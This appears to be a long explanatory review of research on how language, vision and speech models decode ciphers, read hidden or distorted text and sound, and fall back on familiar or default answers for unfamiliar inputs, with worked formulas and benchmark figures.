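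When GPT-4 decoded a sentence about people needing to collaborate with "otters", it wrote "others" instead. To illustrate with invented numbers, if its partial decoding favoured "otters" by 9 to 1, but "others" was 1,000 times as probable in such a sentence, the combined odds would be 1,000 to 9, or about 111 to 1, in favour of "others". The model would then give a fluent, confident and wrong answer, even though the letters alone favoured the right word. If the decoding had favoured "otters" by 100,000 to 1, the combined odds would have been 100 to 1 in favour of "otters". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave much as if it did this calculation, not that GPT-4 actually carries it out.

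The sentence came from a test in which the researchers replaced one word in each message with an unlikely word of similar spelling. Both models restored the likelier word more often than they gave the one in the message. This tendency is useful when the odd word is a typing error, but here it changed the message's meaning.

When a model can barely decode a cipher, its answer depends almost entirely on its prior over text, so the least accurate decodings can be among the most polished. GPT-4's answers for a shift of 10 were on average 68.4 single-character edits from the correct text, compared with 3.4 for rot-13, and many were well-known sayings. It decoded a sentence about a professor who had founded a university and a newspaper as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

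The wording of the request also affects which text is probable. When decoding a cipher with a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "decision" into "decryption", which is rarer in general but likely after instructions about decoding.

### How newer models decode

Working through a cipher step by step helps a model use the evidence in the letters. GPT-4 scored zero on most shift ciphers with ordinary prompts but averaged 32% when it wrote out its reasoning, according to *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024). OpenAI then trained o1 specifically to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 was much more accurate but still sensitive to the probability of the answer. It decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answers were most probable and 47% when they were least probable, and it used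 more reasoning tokens on improbable answers.

Some later models decoded text much more exactly than others. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) included Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet so that A becomes Z. GPT models often came close to the original text without reproducing it exactly, whereas Claude Sonnet did well on both closeness and exact matches across the benchmark.

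Random strings are a stricter test of decoding, since a model can't use likely words to guess the parts it fails to decode. Base64 is a common code that writes any data with 64 printable characters. In *Base64Bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% of strings that were about 130 random characters long. If errors on different characters were independent, that would require about 99.6% accuracy on each character. This is good evidence that a model can learn to do the conversion itself, at least when the code is common.

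Models now seem to have little trouble with rot-13, the easiest case. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) describes an informal test from April 2026 in which Sweigart sent several chatbots a short rot-13 message asking them to call him Christopher. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all did so without being told that the message was in code. But the message used the most common shift and its content was ordinary, so the test reveals little about how models handle rare codes or improbable text.

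An unknown code is much harder. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) swapped the letters of real languages according to a fixed secret table and presented the results to GPT-5.1 as newly discovered languages. They asked the model to guess the original language, work out the cipher, decode the text and translate it into English. For French, Hindi, Turkish and Telugu, it usually guessed that the original language was English. Its decoded texts had almost nothing in common with the originals, and without other help, its English translations were unrelated to them too. Breaking such a cipher normally takes a lot of text, so the short inputs may explain some of the failure. Even so, the model produced a translation when it had no basis for one, much as the image models in İncidelen and colleagues' test supplied a second phrase because the instructions called for it.

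### Learning a code from examples

A prompt can also include word lists or messages with their solutions. Bafna and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a partial dictionary, three translated passages and grammar notes for each disguised language. Its translations into English improved, and the translated passages made it less likely to go off topic. But an automatic grader that counts errors still gave 88.1% of the translations the worst possible score. The added material let the model translate some words without breaking the cipher. When it was also told to decipher the text first, its translations became slightly worse.

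In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured what models learn from examples by replacing words in ordinary language tasks. In one condition, each word always had the same replacement, so "school" always became "apple". In the other, the replacement was random every time, so there was no substitution rule to learn. Both conditions replaced the same words, so any difference in performance must come from the consistency.

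With 20 worked examples, consistent replacement gave higher accuracy than random replacement in 13 of 16 combinations of model and task, though usually by only a few percentage points. When classifying product reviews as positive or negative, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.7% with random replacements and 72.3% with consistent ones. With 50 examples, the scores were 72.5% and 82.6%. A much larger Llama model did better in both conditions, but the gap between the conditions stayed about the same.

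The gap may have a simpler explanation than the partial decoding that Fang and colleagues infer from it. If "love" always becomes "today", a model can learn from the examples that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive, without recovering "love". The researchers deliberately chose examples that shared disguised words with the test review, which would make this shortcut easier. They also found only weak signs of the original words in the models' intermediate layers.

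Examples can teach a model a new key for a familiar kind of code more easily than a new kind of code. Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, trained small models from scratch to infer ciphers from pairs of coded and plain letters. One was the Vigenère cipher, in which a repeating keyword sets how far each letter is shifted along the alphabet. They trained a model only on 32-letter keywords, with a new keyword for every prompt. After 32 pairs, which reveal every shift, it decoded the following letters perfectly. With fewer pairs, it still did better than simple decoding programs on English text but lost most of that advantage on random letters, evidently because it had been using the frequencies of English letters to infer what the pairs had not yet revealed.

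The researchers then changed the length of the keyword. With a 16-letter keyword, the model needed 32 pairs to reach high accuracy, although 16 contain the whole key. With a 20-letter keyword, it stayed near chance however many pairs it received. Both results would be expected if the model simply reuses the shift from 32 letters earlier. A 16-letter keyword also repeats every 32 letters, so that rule still works. With a 20-letter keyword, the letter 32 places back usually has a different shift, so the rule gives the wrong answer. The examples contained all the information the model needed, but it treated them as examples of the only pattern it was trained on.

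Training on a mixture of keyword lengths, from 4 to 32, helped only partly. The resulting model's accuracy levelled off at about 70%, even with 1,535 pairs. A simple program that tried every possible length was always right after 32 pairs.

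## Images and sounds that people can still recognise

Distorting a picture or a recording may remove information, unlike cutting text into unusual tokens, so researchers check whether people can still read or understand the result.

### People as the standard

A person who correctly transcribes a random-looking web address must have read it from the picture. Correctly transcribing an ordinary sentence is weaker evidence that the person could read the picture, because people can guess some of the words.

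*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) tested how well listeners understood recordings of a Czech speaker whose condition severely affects speech. It measured their character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the length of the correct text. Eight people who did not know the speaker averaged 1.18, so they understood practically nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 0.71, and the best of them scored 0.42. That assistant had a good idea of what the speaker was likely to say, which may explain part of the advantage.

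People's failure to recognise an input is weaker evidence that the information is missing. In *How Private is Low-Frequency Speech Audio in the Wild?* (2024), people did slightly worse than an open-source speech recogniser at transcribing recordings that kept only the low frequencies. The recordings evidently still held some words that people missed.

Human scores also depend on practice. According to *Perceptual Learning of Noise-Vocoded Speech Under Divided Attention*, listeners can improve by about 30% within five trials of a new distortion. Some experiments train listeners for hours, and *Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations* lists this training among the reasons human and model scores are hard to compare. People can also squint or step back from a picture, whereas a model usually receives it once, at one size.

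### Hidden text that people read and models miss

Peng and colleagues scored transcriptions of their 1,076 moderation pictures by average normalised Levenshtein similarity, or ANLS. For each text, the score is

1 − (number of edits needed to correct the transcription) / (length of the longer text)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. If the number of edits is at least half the length of the longer text, the score is zero. Misreading "example.com" as "exarnple.com" counts as two edits, and the longer text has 12 characters, so the score is 1 − 2/12, or 83.3 out of 100. The table shows average scores for the original pictures and for two smaller versions.

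| Reader | Original | One eighth of the width and height | 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

Larger models did no better than the smallest one. The ranking partly reflects language, since nearly all the pictures mix Chinese and Latin characters. Claude and Qwen3.5-9B both scored 33.5 on the Latin letters, and Claude scored lower only on the Chinese characters.

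GPT-6 Astra, which had the lowest score, failed on 947 of the original pictures, and in 561 of those cases it replied that it could not read the text or view the image. Claude and Gemini never did so. This difference may depend on the prompt, since GPT-6 Astra answered a simpler question about such pictures by saying, like the other two, that there was no text. Claude gave an empty answer for 437 pictures and a transcription that scored zero for 307, and Gemini's figures were 445 and 371. These two models therefore overlooked text somewhat more often than they misread it, although a transcription with a few correct letters can also score zero.

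Shrinking the pictures to 40 by 40 pixels nearly eliminated Gemini's empty answers, leaving 21, and more than doubled its score. Claude's empty answers also fell, to 162, but the number of its transcriptions that scored zero rose to 607.

### Where the characters get lost

To find the cause, the researchers examined Qwen3.5-9B. Its vision encoder divides a picture into patches and computes a list of activations for each. The researchers averaged these lists over the whole picture and trained probes on the averages. They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

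On 500 pairs of generated pictures, one with hidden text and one without, the probes detected the text with an AUC of 0.956 to 0.981, depending on the layer. The image generator made both pictures in each pair by the same process, using a blank pattern for the one without text, so that the probes could not simply learn to recognise traces of the process. They may still have responded to any strong coarse pattern, since the comparison pictures had none. The probes were much worse at identifying individual characters. With ten possible characters in each script, the AUC peaked at 0.718 for Chinese and 0.612 for Latin.

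Averaging over the whole picture mixes the few patches that contain strokes with many that don't. When the researchers averaged only the patches with strokes, the AUC in the best layer was 0.774. But the selected patches trace the shape of the character, which might itself help the probe. To test this, the researchers tried random patches from the area around the text, which gave 0.684, and moved the stroke-shaped selection to another position, which gave 0.649. Random patches from the text area also did better than the same number from the whole picture, so knowing roughly where the text is helps, and knowing exactly where the strokes are helps more.

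Shrinking a picture makes hidden text easier to read, possibly because it removes fine detail or because it reduces the number of visual tokens, the units in which the language model receives the picture. Blurring the moderation pictures at full size, which removes detail but keeps the usual number of tokens (a median of 400), raised the score from 26.4 to 39.3. Reducing the pictures to 64 tokens gave only 29.2, but adding strong blur raised that to 67.0. Raising the contrast without removing detail gave 25.9, so low contrast is unlikely to be what makes the text hard to read.

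Fine detail is evidently a major obstacle. The effect of token count is less clear, because making the 64-token version also removes some detail. Blurring and token reduction helped far more together than their separate effects would suggest, but the combined test also used a stronger blur.

Qwen3.5-9B is also the unchanged model whose score rose to 59.0 when it received a shrunken copy along with the original. The copy also changed its errors. At the position of the Chinese character for "search", most of the likely alternatives changed from characters that sound similar to characters that look similar. Without the copy, the model had apparently relied more on its expectations about language, as GPT-4 did when it decoded "otters" as "others". But adding a copy reduced the model's score on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, from 86.7 to 52.4.

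### Training a model to read the original

Peng and colleagues then retrained Qwen3.5-9B to read hidden text from the original picture alone. They used two copies of the model. The teacher, whose weights stayed fixed, received the picture, a shrunken copy and the correct transcription. The student received only the picture and generated its own transcription. At each token, training moved the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student scored 88.6 on hidden text, compared with 72.5 for ordinary fine-tuning on correct transcriptions. Ordinary fine-tuning also reduced performance on other tasks more. On DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, it lowered the score from 95.9 to 64.7, whereas the student scored 93.0.

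Retraining only the language part of the model barely improved the score, to 29.3, while retraining only the vision encoder raised it to 71.1. Billa found the opposite for the speech model Ultravox, where training the language model alone was enough. In Qwen3.5-9B, the main problem seems to be that the encoder does not represent the characters in a form the language model can easily learn to use. Full retraining raised the probe's AUC for Chinese characters from 0.718 to 0.975.

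The retrained model uses the patches on and around the strokes. Replacing their activations with an average of the others lowered its accuracy on generated pictures from 90.5% to 71.5%, while replacing the same number of background patches made almost no difference. The training method doesn't work for every model. It raised InternVL 3.5-8B's score from 12.1 to 73.4, but Ministral 3-3B's only from 6.9 to 12.5, apparently because Ministral's teacher often wrote something other than the transcription given in its prompt.

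### Why two studies disagree about zooming out

An earlier study, *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025), reported that shrinking pictures almost completely solves the problem. Its benchmark, HC-Bench, has 56 pictures with hidden words and 56 with hidden objects. When asked directly about the full-size pictures, 11 models scored between 0% and 5.4%. When the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models scored between 91% and 100%.

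Peng and colleagues found much smaller gains on the 56 pictures with words. The five models in the table above read 1.8% to 5.4% of them at full size, 12.5% to 33.9% at one eighth of the width and height, and 8.9% to 25.0% at 40 by 40 pixels. Peng and colleagues do not explain why their gains were smaller. Their study was the later one and used newer models, so weaker models are an unlikely reason. Differences in the test procedures are more plausible reasons.

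When a model failed the direct question, Li and colleagues asked a second question that named the answer, such as whether the word "POLO" was in the picture. Confirming a word takes much less information than transcribing it, and the scores for shrunken pictures combine answers given with and without this hint. The hints hardly helped at full size, so the models were not agreeing with every suggestion. But a faint pattern in a small picture might make a model more willing to agree, and only a test that also suggested wrong words could rule this out.

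The studies also resized pictures differently. In the later study, the software that prepares pictures for the model enlarged small ones again, to about 256 by 256 pixels. Shrinking to one eighth leaves the largest HC-Bench pictures about 180 pixels long, outside the range that Li and colleagues found worked best. The 40-pixel version was inside that range, but making a picture square distorts its letters unless it was already square. These differences could easily have affected the results, but neither study measured how much.

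Human scores on HC-Bench make the earlier result more surprising. Peng and colleagues had two people read the pictures, squinting if they wished. On average, these readers recovered the hidden text in only 35.7% of the pictures. Some of the words are rare, and some are in scripts the readers may not have known. A model could also do better than people on very small pictures. İncidelen and colleagues' results for shrunken pictures suggest that near-perfect scores are possible, at least when shrinking completely removes the competing outlines. For HC-Bench, the range of 91–100% is best treated as an upper estimate of what models can read without help.

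Li and colleagues attribute the failure at full size to redundancy. They counted about 1,000 nearly identical visual tokens in full-size pictures and about 10 in shrunken ones. But a smaller picture has fewer tokens of every kind, so this count would fall anyway, and in the later study, reducing the number of tokens did little by itself. According to both studies, adjusting contrast is not enough.

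### Speech in pieces

*Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) compares four speech recognisers (DeepSpeech, wav2vec 2.0, Fairseq-S2T and Silero) with published results on human listeners. The recognisers, all now several generations old, correctly transcribed about 80% of words in normal recordings.

The researchers cut recordings into short windows, altered the sound within each window and joined the windows again. People understand speech perfectly when every window of 5 to 50 milliseconds plays backwards, and still understand some of it when the windows exceed 100 milliseconds. The networks followed this pattern closely, although none had trained on reversed speech. Shuffling the sound within each window was more destructive, making speech unrecognisable to both people and networks at windows of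 about 2 milliseconds. People's and networks' recognition also declined in similar ways when the researchers stretched or compressed the speech by up to a factor of four, or averaged it into coarse blocks like the pixels of a low-resolution picture.

Adolfi and colleagues caution that networks and people may score similarly without processing speech in the same way. If the information about words lies mostly at certain time scales, any recogniser that depends on it will fail when those scales are destroyed. The networks also matched human performance less closely when noise or silence replaced parts of the recording. They differed from one another in these tests, and wav2vec 2.0 was the most human-like.

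People and the networks differed most clearly on what the researchers call repackaged speech. The researchers compressed the sound in each window and added silence after it. Halving the length of the sound and adding an equal length of silence, for example, restored the recording's original duration. People struggle to understand strongly compressed speech, but they recover much of it when the silences restore the original timing, and do worse again when the silences are longer. All four networks only got worse as the silences grew.

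The silences add no information about the words, but they help people by spacing out the same sounds to a pace that people can process. Similarly, shrinking an image can help a model use information that was already in the original. Some theories hold that the pauses restore landmarks in the loudness of speech, and others that they let brain rhythms keep up. Adolfi and colleagues argue that networks would need a different design, rather than more training or greater size, to recover in the same way. Their experiment did not test that prediction because it did not retrain any networks.

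### What newer audio models miss

Newer speech recognisers sometimes do better than people. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* cites a comparison in which Whisper-large-v3 outperformed native listeners in most kinds of noise and matched them in recordings from a pub.

Other distortions still cause serious errors. Noise-vocoded speech keeps only the changes in loudness within frequency bands, called channels, and fills each band with noise. In *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (2024), Whisper did well with 16 or 64 channels, but with very few channels its character error rate reached almost 2. A rate of 2 requires at least as many added characters as the correct text contains, so Whisper was writing a lot of text that nobody had spoken. A model trained to recognise speakers as well as words had a much lower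 error rate with one or four channels.

People can also understand sine-wave speech, which replaces a voice with a few changing tones. It lacks the acoustic features that models usually rely on, so *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using it in tests to tell people from programs. Changing the speed of speech can also affect people and models differently. In *AIx Speed* (2024), faster speech made recognition worse for both people and a speech recogniser, but slower speech made it worse for the recogniser and hardly affected people. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) also found that Whisper's errors do not follow the pattern of human errors when the speed varies, and warns against using its error rate to estimate how well people will understand a recording.

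Sometimes the model never receives the sound. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current dictation systems on 16 clips of whispered speech. Four systems left out between 26% and 32% of the words, and the others left out at most 3%. For one of the four, based on a Qwen model, the researchers traced the loss to their own software, which processed the audio before it reached the model. They then ran a test with recordings of 107 people reading the same passage normally and in a whisper. One version of OpenAI's Whisper used a detector to discard audio without speech, and its error rate rose from 1.0% on normal speech to 42.9% on whispers, mostly because of missing words. The error rates of several other systems, including Gemini, changed by less than one percentage point. A faulty detector creates what Wang and Dai call a communication gap, which training the recogniser cannot close.

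Information can also go unused inside a model. *VocalGrad* (2026) tested whether audio language models detect changes to a voice or its surroundings. Information about volume and noise remained in the activations through all the layers, but the final step that produces the answer used it poorly. For some other changes, linear probes recovered less of the information with each layer. Fixing only the final step might therefore help with volume and noise but would probably help less with the others.

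### Whether models make the same errors as people

Even when a model and a person recognise the same number of distorted pictures, they may fail on different ones. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of 31 image models with those of people on pictures from 16 categories. The pictures had 14 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and reduced contrast. Levels of blur and noise can't be compared directly, so the researchers put all the distortions on one scale according to how much they reduced human accuracy.

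The scale first converts an accuracy a into ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The score for a distortion is then

Δ = (average for distorted pictures − average for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures

For undistorted pictures, the converted accuracies averaged about 2.14 (89% correct), with a standard deviation of about 0.28. If a distortion reduced people's accuracy to 50%, the converted accuracy would be zero and the distortion would score −2.14/0.28, or about −7.6. The distortions fell into four groups by score, from those with almost no effect to those that left people doing no better than chance. The researchers left out the last group when they ranked the models, since people's errors there are mostly random.

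They measured whether two observers fail on the same pictures by error consistency:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. For the pictures that both got wrong, a second measure compares how often they chose the same wrong category with how often they would by chance.

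People agreed with each other about which pictures were hard more than almost any model agreed with them. Under moderate distortion, however, several models gave the same wrong answers as people nearly as often as other people did. Some distorted pictures evidently lead people and models to the same mistake.

Models trained on both pictures and text, such as CLIP and BLIP, made the most consistently human-like errors. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks, which apply small filters across a picture, resembled people more than vision transformers did, although the transformers were often more accurate. Under strong distortion, the transformers resembled people more. Xu, Dickens and colleagues can't say how much of this comes from the models' design and how much from their training. Only four people took part in each condition. None of the models is a current chat model, so the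 results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would make more human-like errors.

### Noise that a model recognises

In the reverse case, a model recognises something that people can't. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a network's activations at one stage for an ordinary photograph or spoken word. They then adjusted random noise step by step until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. The result, called a model metamer, can be physically very different from the original, but the network gives it the same label.

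People sorted the visual metamers into 16 categories. For the spoken ones, they chose the words they heard from a list of 793. Metamers matched at early stages of a network were usually recognisable. Those matched at late stages often looked or sounded like noise, and people's accuracy fell close to chance. The same happened with networks that had learned without labels and with networks trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify inputs altered to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than natural pictures and sounds.

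Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. This suggests that each network ignores some differences between inputs that other networks detect and that the task does not require it to ignore.

Metamers are another reason not to assume that an input carries no information just because people can't recognise it. The researchers derived the noise from a particular photograph, say of a dog, so it carries information about that photograph. The network can recover the label "dog" from it, although no person would say that it shows a dog. The network can't correct the answer later, because every stage after the matched one receives practically the same activations as it would from the photograph.

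## Why networks give unfamiliar inputs familiar meanings

A trained network computes an output for any input of the right size, but its training examples do not determine what it should output for inputs unlike them.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. The networks differed only in the function each unit applies to its input. All three matched the curve almost exactly within that range but diverged from it immediately outside. One continued in roughly straight lines, and another levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of the third type gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000. A network can extrapolate correctly if the true function happens to have the right shape. For example, a network that computes with straight-line pieces can learn the absolute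 value of x from a limited range and remain accurate far outside it.

### A learned repertoire

An image classifier has a fixed list of labels and computes a score s for each. Its last step is usually the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

These probabilities add up to 1, so the classifier has to divide all of its confidence among the labels it has. It can't answer "none of these" unless its developers included that label. A language model uses the same function to choose among its tokens. It can write that a text is illegible only if its training made those words probable in such a situation.

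The activations inside the network are limited in a similar way. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) describes a deep network as a filter that keeps what distinguishes the training classes and removes most other information. Each unit in a convolutional network responds most strongly when part of its input matches a learned pattern. An unfamiliar picture matches most of these patterns weakly and a few by accident, often in combinations that never occurred in training. Later layers receive only these responses, so they treat the picture as a mixture of familiar patterns. This is consistent with the many unrelated ImageNet labels given to the rangoli that Ponde and colleagues tested.

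A mixture of familiar parts can also describe an unfamiliar input correctly. This may be why Qwen-2.5 handled one token per character well, since single characters were familiar to it, though long sequences of them were not. A network's limited repertoire explains why its misreadings tend to be familiar ones, but it doesn't predict which inputs the network will misread or how confident it will be.

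### Confidence that grows with distance

Suppose a classifier sorts fruit into plums and apples by weight. The plums in its training data weigh about 60 grams and the apples about 180. Training gives "plum" a constant score of 0 and "apple" a score of

s = (weight − 120) / 20

The softmax probability of "apple" is then exp(s) / (exp(s) + 1). Someone replaces the scale with one that shows ounces, and later puts a melon on the original scale.

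| Item on the scale | Number received | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plum, in grams | 60 | Plum | 95.3% |
| Apple, in grams | 180 | Apple | 95.3% |
| Apple, in ounces | 6.35 | Plum | 99.7% |
| Melon, in grams | 1,500 | Apple | Over 99.9999% |

The apple's weight in ounces carries the same information as its weight in grams, since anyone who knows the unit can convert it. Yet the classifier misreads the apple as a plum, with more confidence than it has for a typical plum. The melon is new content, because neither label is correct for it. Both numbers are outside the range of the training data, and each is farther from the 120-gram boundary than the familiar class on its side. The score measures only distance from that boundary, not whether any training example was nearby.

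Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a similar result for much larger networks. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If someone multiplies an input x by an ever larger number α, the result eventually stays in a single region. There, the score for class k is

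α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead by an amount that grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have the same v in that region. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't prevent it.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and can't be multiplied indefinitely. The fruit classifier has a similar limit on one side, because a fruit's weight can't be below zero. Its confidence in "plum" therefore never exceeds 99.8%.

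Not every classifier becomes more confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by how close it is to stored training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when no example is close. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU classifier, and the probability of that class comes to dominate the others as the input moves away from the training data.

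### Falling back on a default answer

If confidence usually grew with unfamiliarity, it would be useless for recognising unfamiliar pictures. But Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar image sets with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the dataset and network. Their explanation is that unfamiliar pictures usually produce weaker activations in the last layer. If z is the list of last-layer activations and wᵢ the list of weights for label i, the score is

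sᵢ = (length of wᵢ) × (length of z) × cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the two lists. A shorter z brings all the scores closer together. With two labels whose scores differ by 4, the network is 98.2% confident. Halving the length of z reduces this to 88.1%, and halving it again reduces it to 73.1%.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a more general pattern across eight datasets of images and text, in which networks' outputs tended to move towards a default answer as inputs became less like the training data. This default, called the optimal constant solution, is the best single answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, it gives each label a probability equal to that label's frequency in the training data. For a network that predicts a number under squared error, it is the average training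 value. Some of the tests changed only the form of familiar content, for example by giving sketches to a classifier trained on photographs.

To find the cause, the researchers followed the activations through the layers. Each layer's weights respond mainly to a limited set of directions, and a smaller share of the activation from an unfamiliar input lies along them, so the input's signal shrinks with each layer. The remaining activation comes mostly from the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the activations in a late layer to zero, leaving only the constants, the output was close to the default.

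*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) suggests how the constants come to hold this answer. Early in training, the bias terms drive networks to learn mostly the average of the correct outputs. Networks may default to this average when an input has none of the details they later learned to respond to.

When a network gives only its default answer, as the lamp model did by always answering 50%, the input has no effect on the output. But a user may see only the most probable label. If 90% of the training scans were healthy, the default is 90% "healthy", and a patient could receive a "healthy" result that their scan did not affect. Rocha and colleagues likewise warn that a plausible constant may arouse less suspicion than an absurd number.

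Developers can choose the default. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action on a ten-class image task, with 1 point for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A label chosen without looking at the image is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. Declining is therefore the best default, and the network declined more often as noise increased. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, even though its probabilities also moved towards their default.

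Rocha and colleagues try to reconcile the default answers with the results on extrapolation. They expect runaway outputs from networks that predict an unlimited number from a few inputs, and default answers from networks with many inputs, limited outputs or layers that rescale activations. The rescaling can't be essential, though, because Kang and colleagues found that the signal also shrinks in networks without it. Limiting the output doesn't rule out high confidence either, since a softmax probability can approach 1.

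More recently, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proved a similar result for models that predict labels for new table rows from labelled rows supplied with them. If a new row is so unfamiliar that the model gives about equal weight to all the labelled rows, the model averages them and produces the same prediction for every such row. The proof relies heavily on the assumption of equal weights, and it remains to be shown how often real rows are unfamiliar enough to satisfy it.

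Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarially altered digits produced larger activations than normal digits, and the network's outputs moved away from the default. A network trained to guess people's ages from photographs gave guesses closer to its default when the researchers blurred the faces, but gave higher ages when they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, the noisy faces are a clear case of misreading, because the unfamiliar noise happened to match a pattern that the network already associated with age.

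In image tests by Pearce and colleagues, when the softmax failed to flag an unfamiliar picture, the usual reason was that the picture's last-layer activations resembled those of familiar pictures. They found that such overlap is a more common cause of failure than extrapolation. For later steps that use only these activations, the activations provide little evidence that the picture is unusual.

### Familiar features from pure noise

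Suresh and colleagues looked for familiar patterns inside networks that receive meaningless inputs. They gave a CLIP image model 1.3 million images of random noise and trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the activations from each of its 12 layers. To see what the autoencoders' features respond to, they ran 50,000 real photographs through the model and collected the 16 that activated each one most strongly.

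The researchers called a feature interpretable if the labels of its 16 photographs were very similar in meaning, with an average cosine similarity above 0.75. Many features met this standard. Those from early layers mostly matched textures and repeated patterns, while some in layer 6 matched furry dogs or cheeseburgers and some in layer 12 matched elephants or jack-o'-lanterns. They also tested whether they could steer the model with a feature by adding its direction to the activations for 32 unrelated photographs. A feature passed only if the model then gave all 32 the feature's label. A smaller share of features passed this test, mainly in the early and middle layers.

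Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model imposes learned concepts on noise, but the names of the features come from photographs. A feature called "furry dog" is a direction that helps to describe the activations from noise and is also strongly present in the activations from photographs of dogs. The name doesn't show that noise activates the feature as strongly as a dog does. Any direction in the model's activations has some photographs that score highest on it, and those photographs will often share a subject because the model gives similar photographs similar activations.

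In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Another language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, the features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in larger models. But many of them responded to just one or a few tokens, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to more varied text. Autoencoders may still find something of interest in trained models, but Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores can't establish that they have.

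Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model random numbers in place of its usual representation of each token, and the resulting features scored close to chance. This need not contradict the image results, because Suresh and colleagues judged their features by real photographs, while Heap and colleagues used text that had no consistent relation to the random numbers it accompanied. The contrast supports the worry that the photographs supply much of the apparent meaning.

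Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language models intact but restricted the autoencoders, for example by fixing their directions at random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72. The version that came closest to normal autoencoders was only partly random, because it could adjust each direction as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. This allows a component of up to 0.6 along some learned direction, which is large in a space with thousands of dimensions.

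The steering test is the strongest evidence from the noise experiment, because it shows that later layers of the trained model respond to the direction in the expected way, a learned response that an untrained network would lack. But adding a random direction might also push a photograph's activations towards those of the photographs that score highest on it. Suresh and colleagues didn't test random directions in this way, or repeat the noise experiment on an untrained image model. Their controls make it unlikely that the steerable features are artefacts of the autoencoder, but they don't establish that noise activates meaningful directions more than chance would predict.

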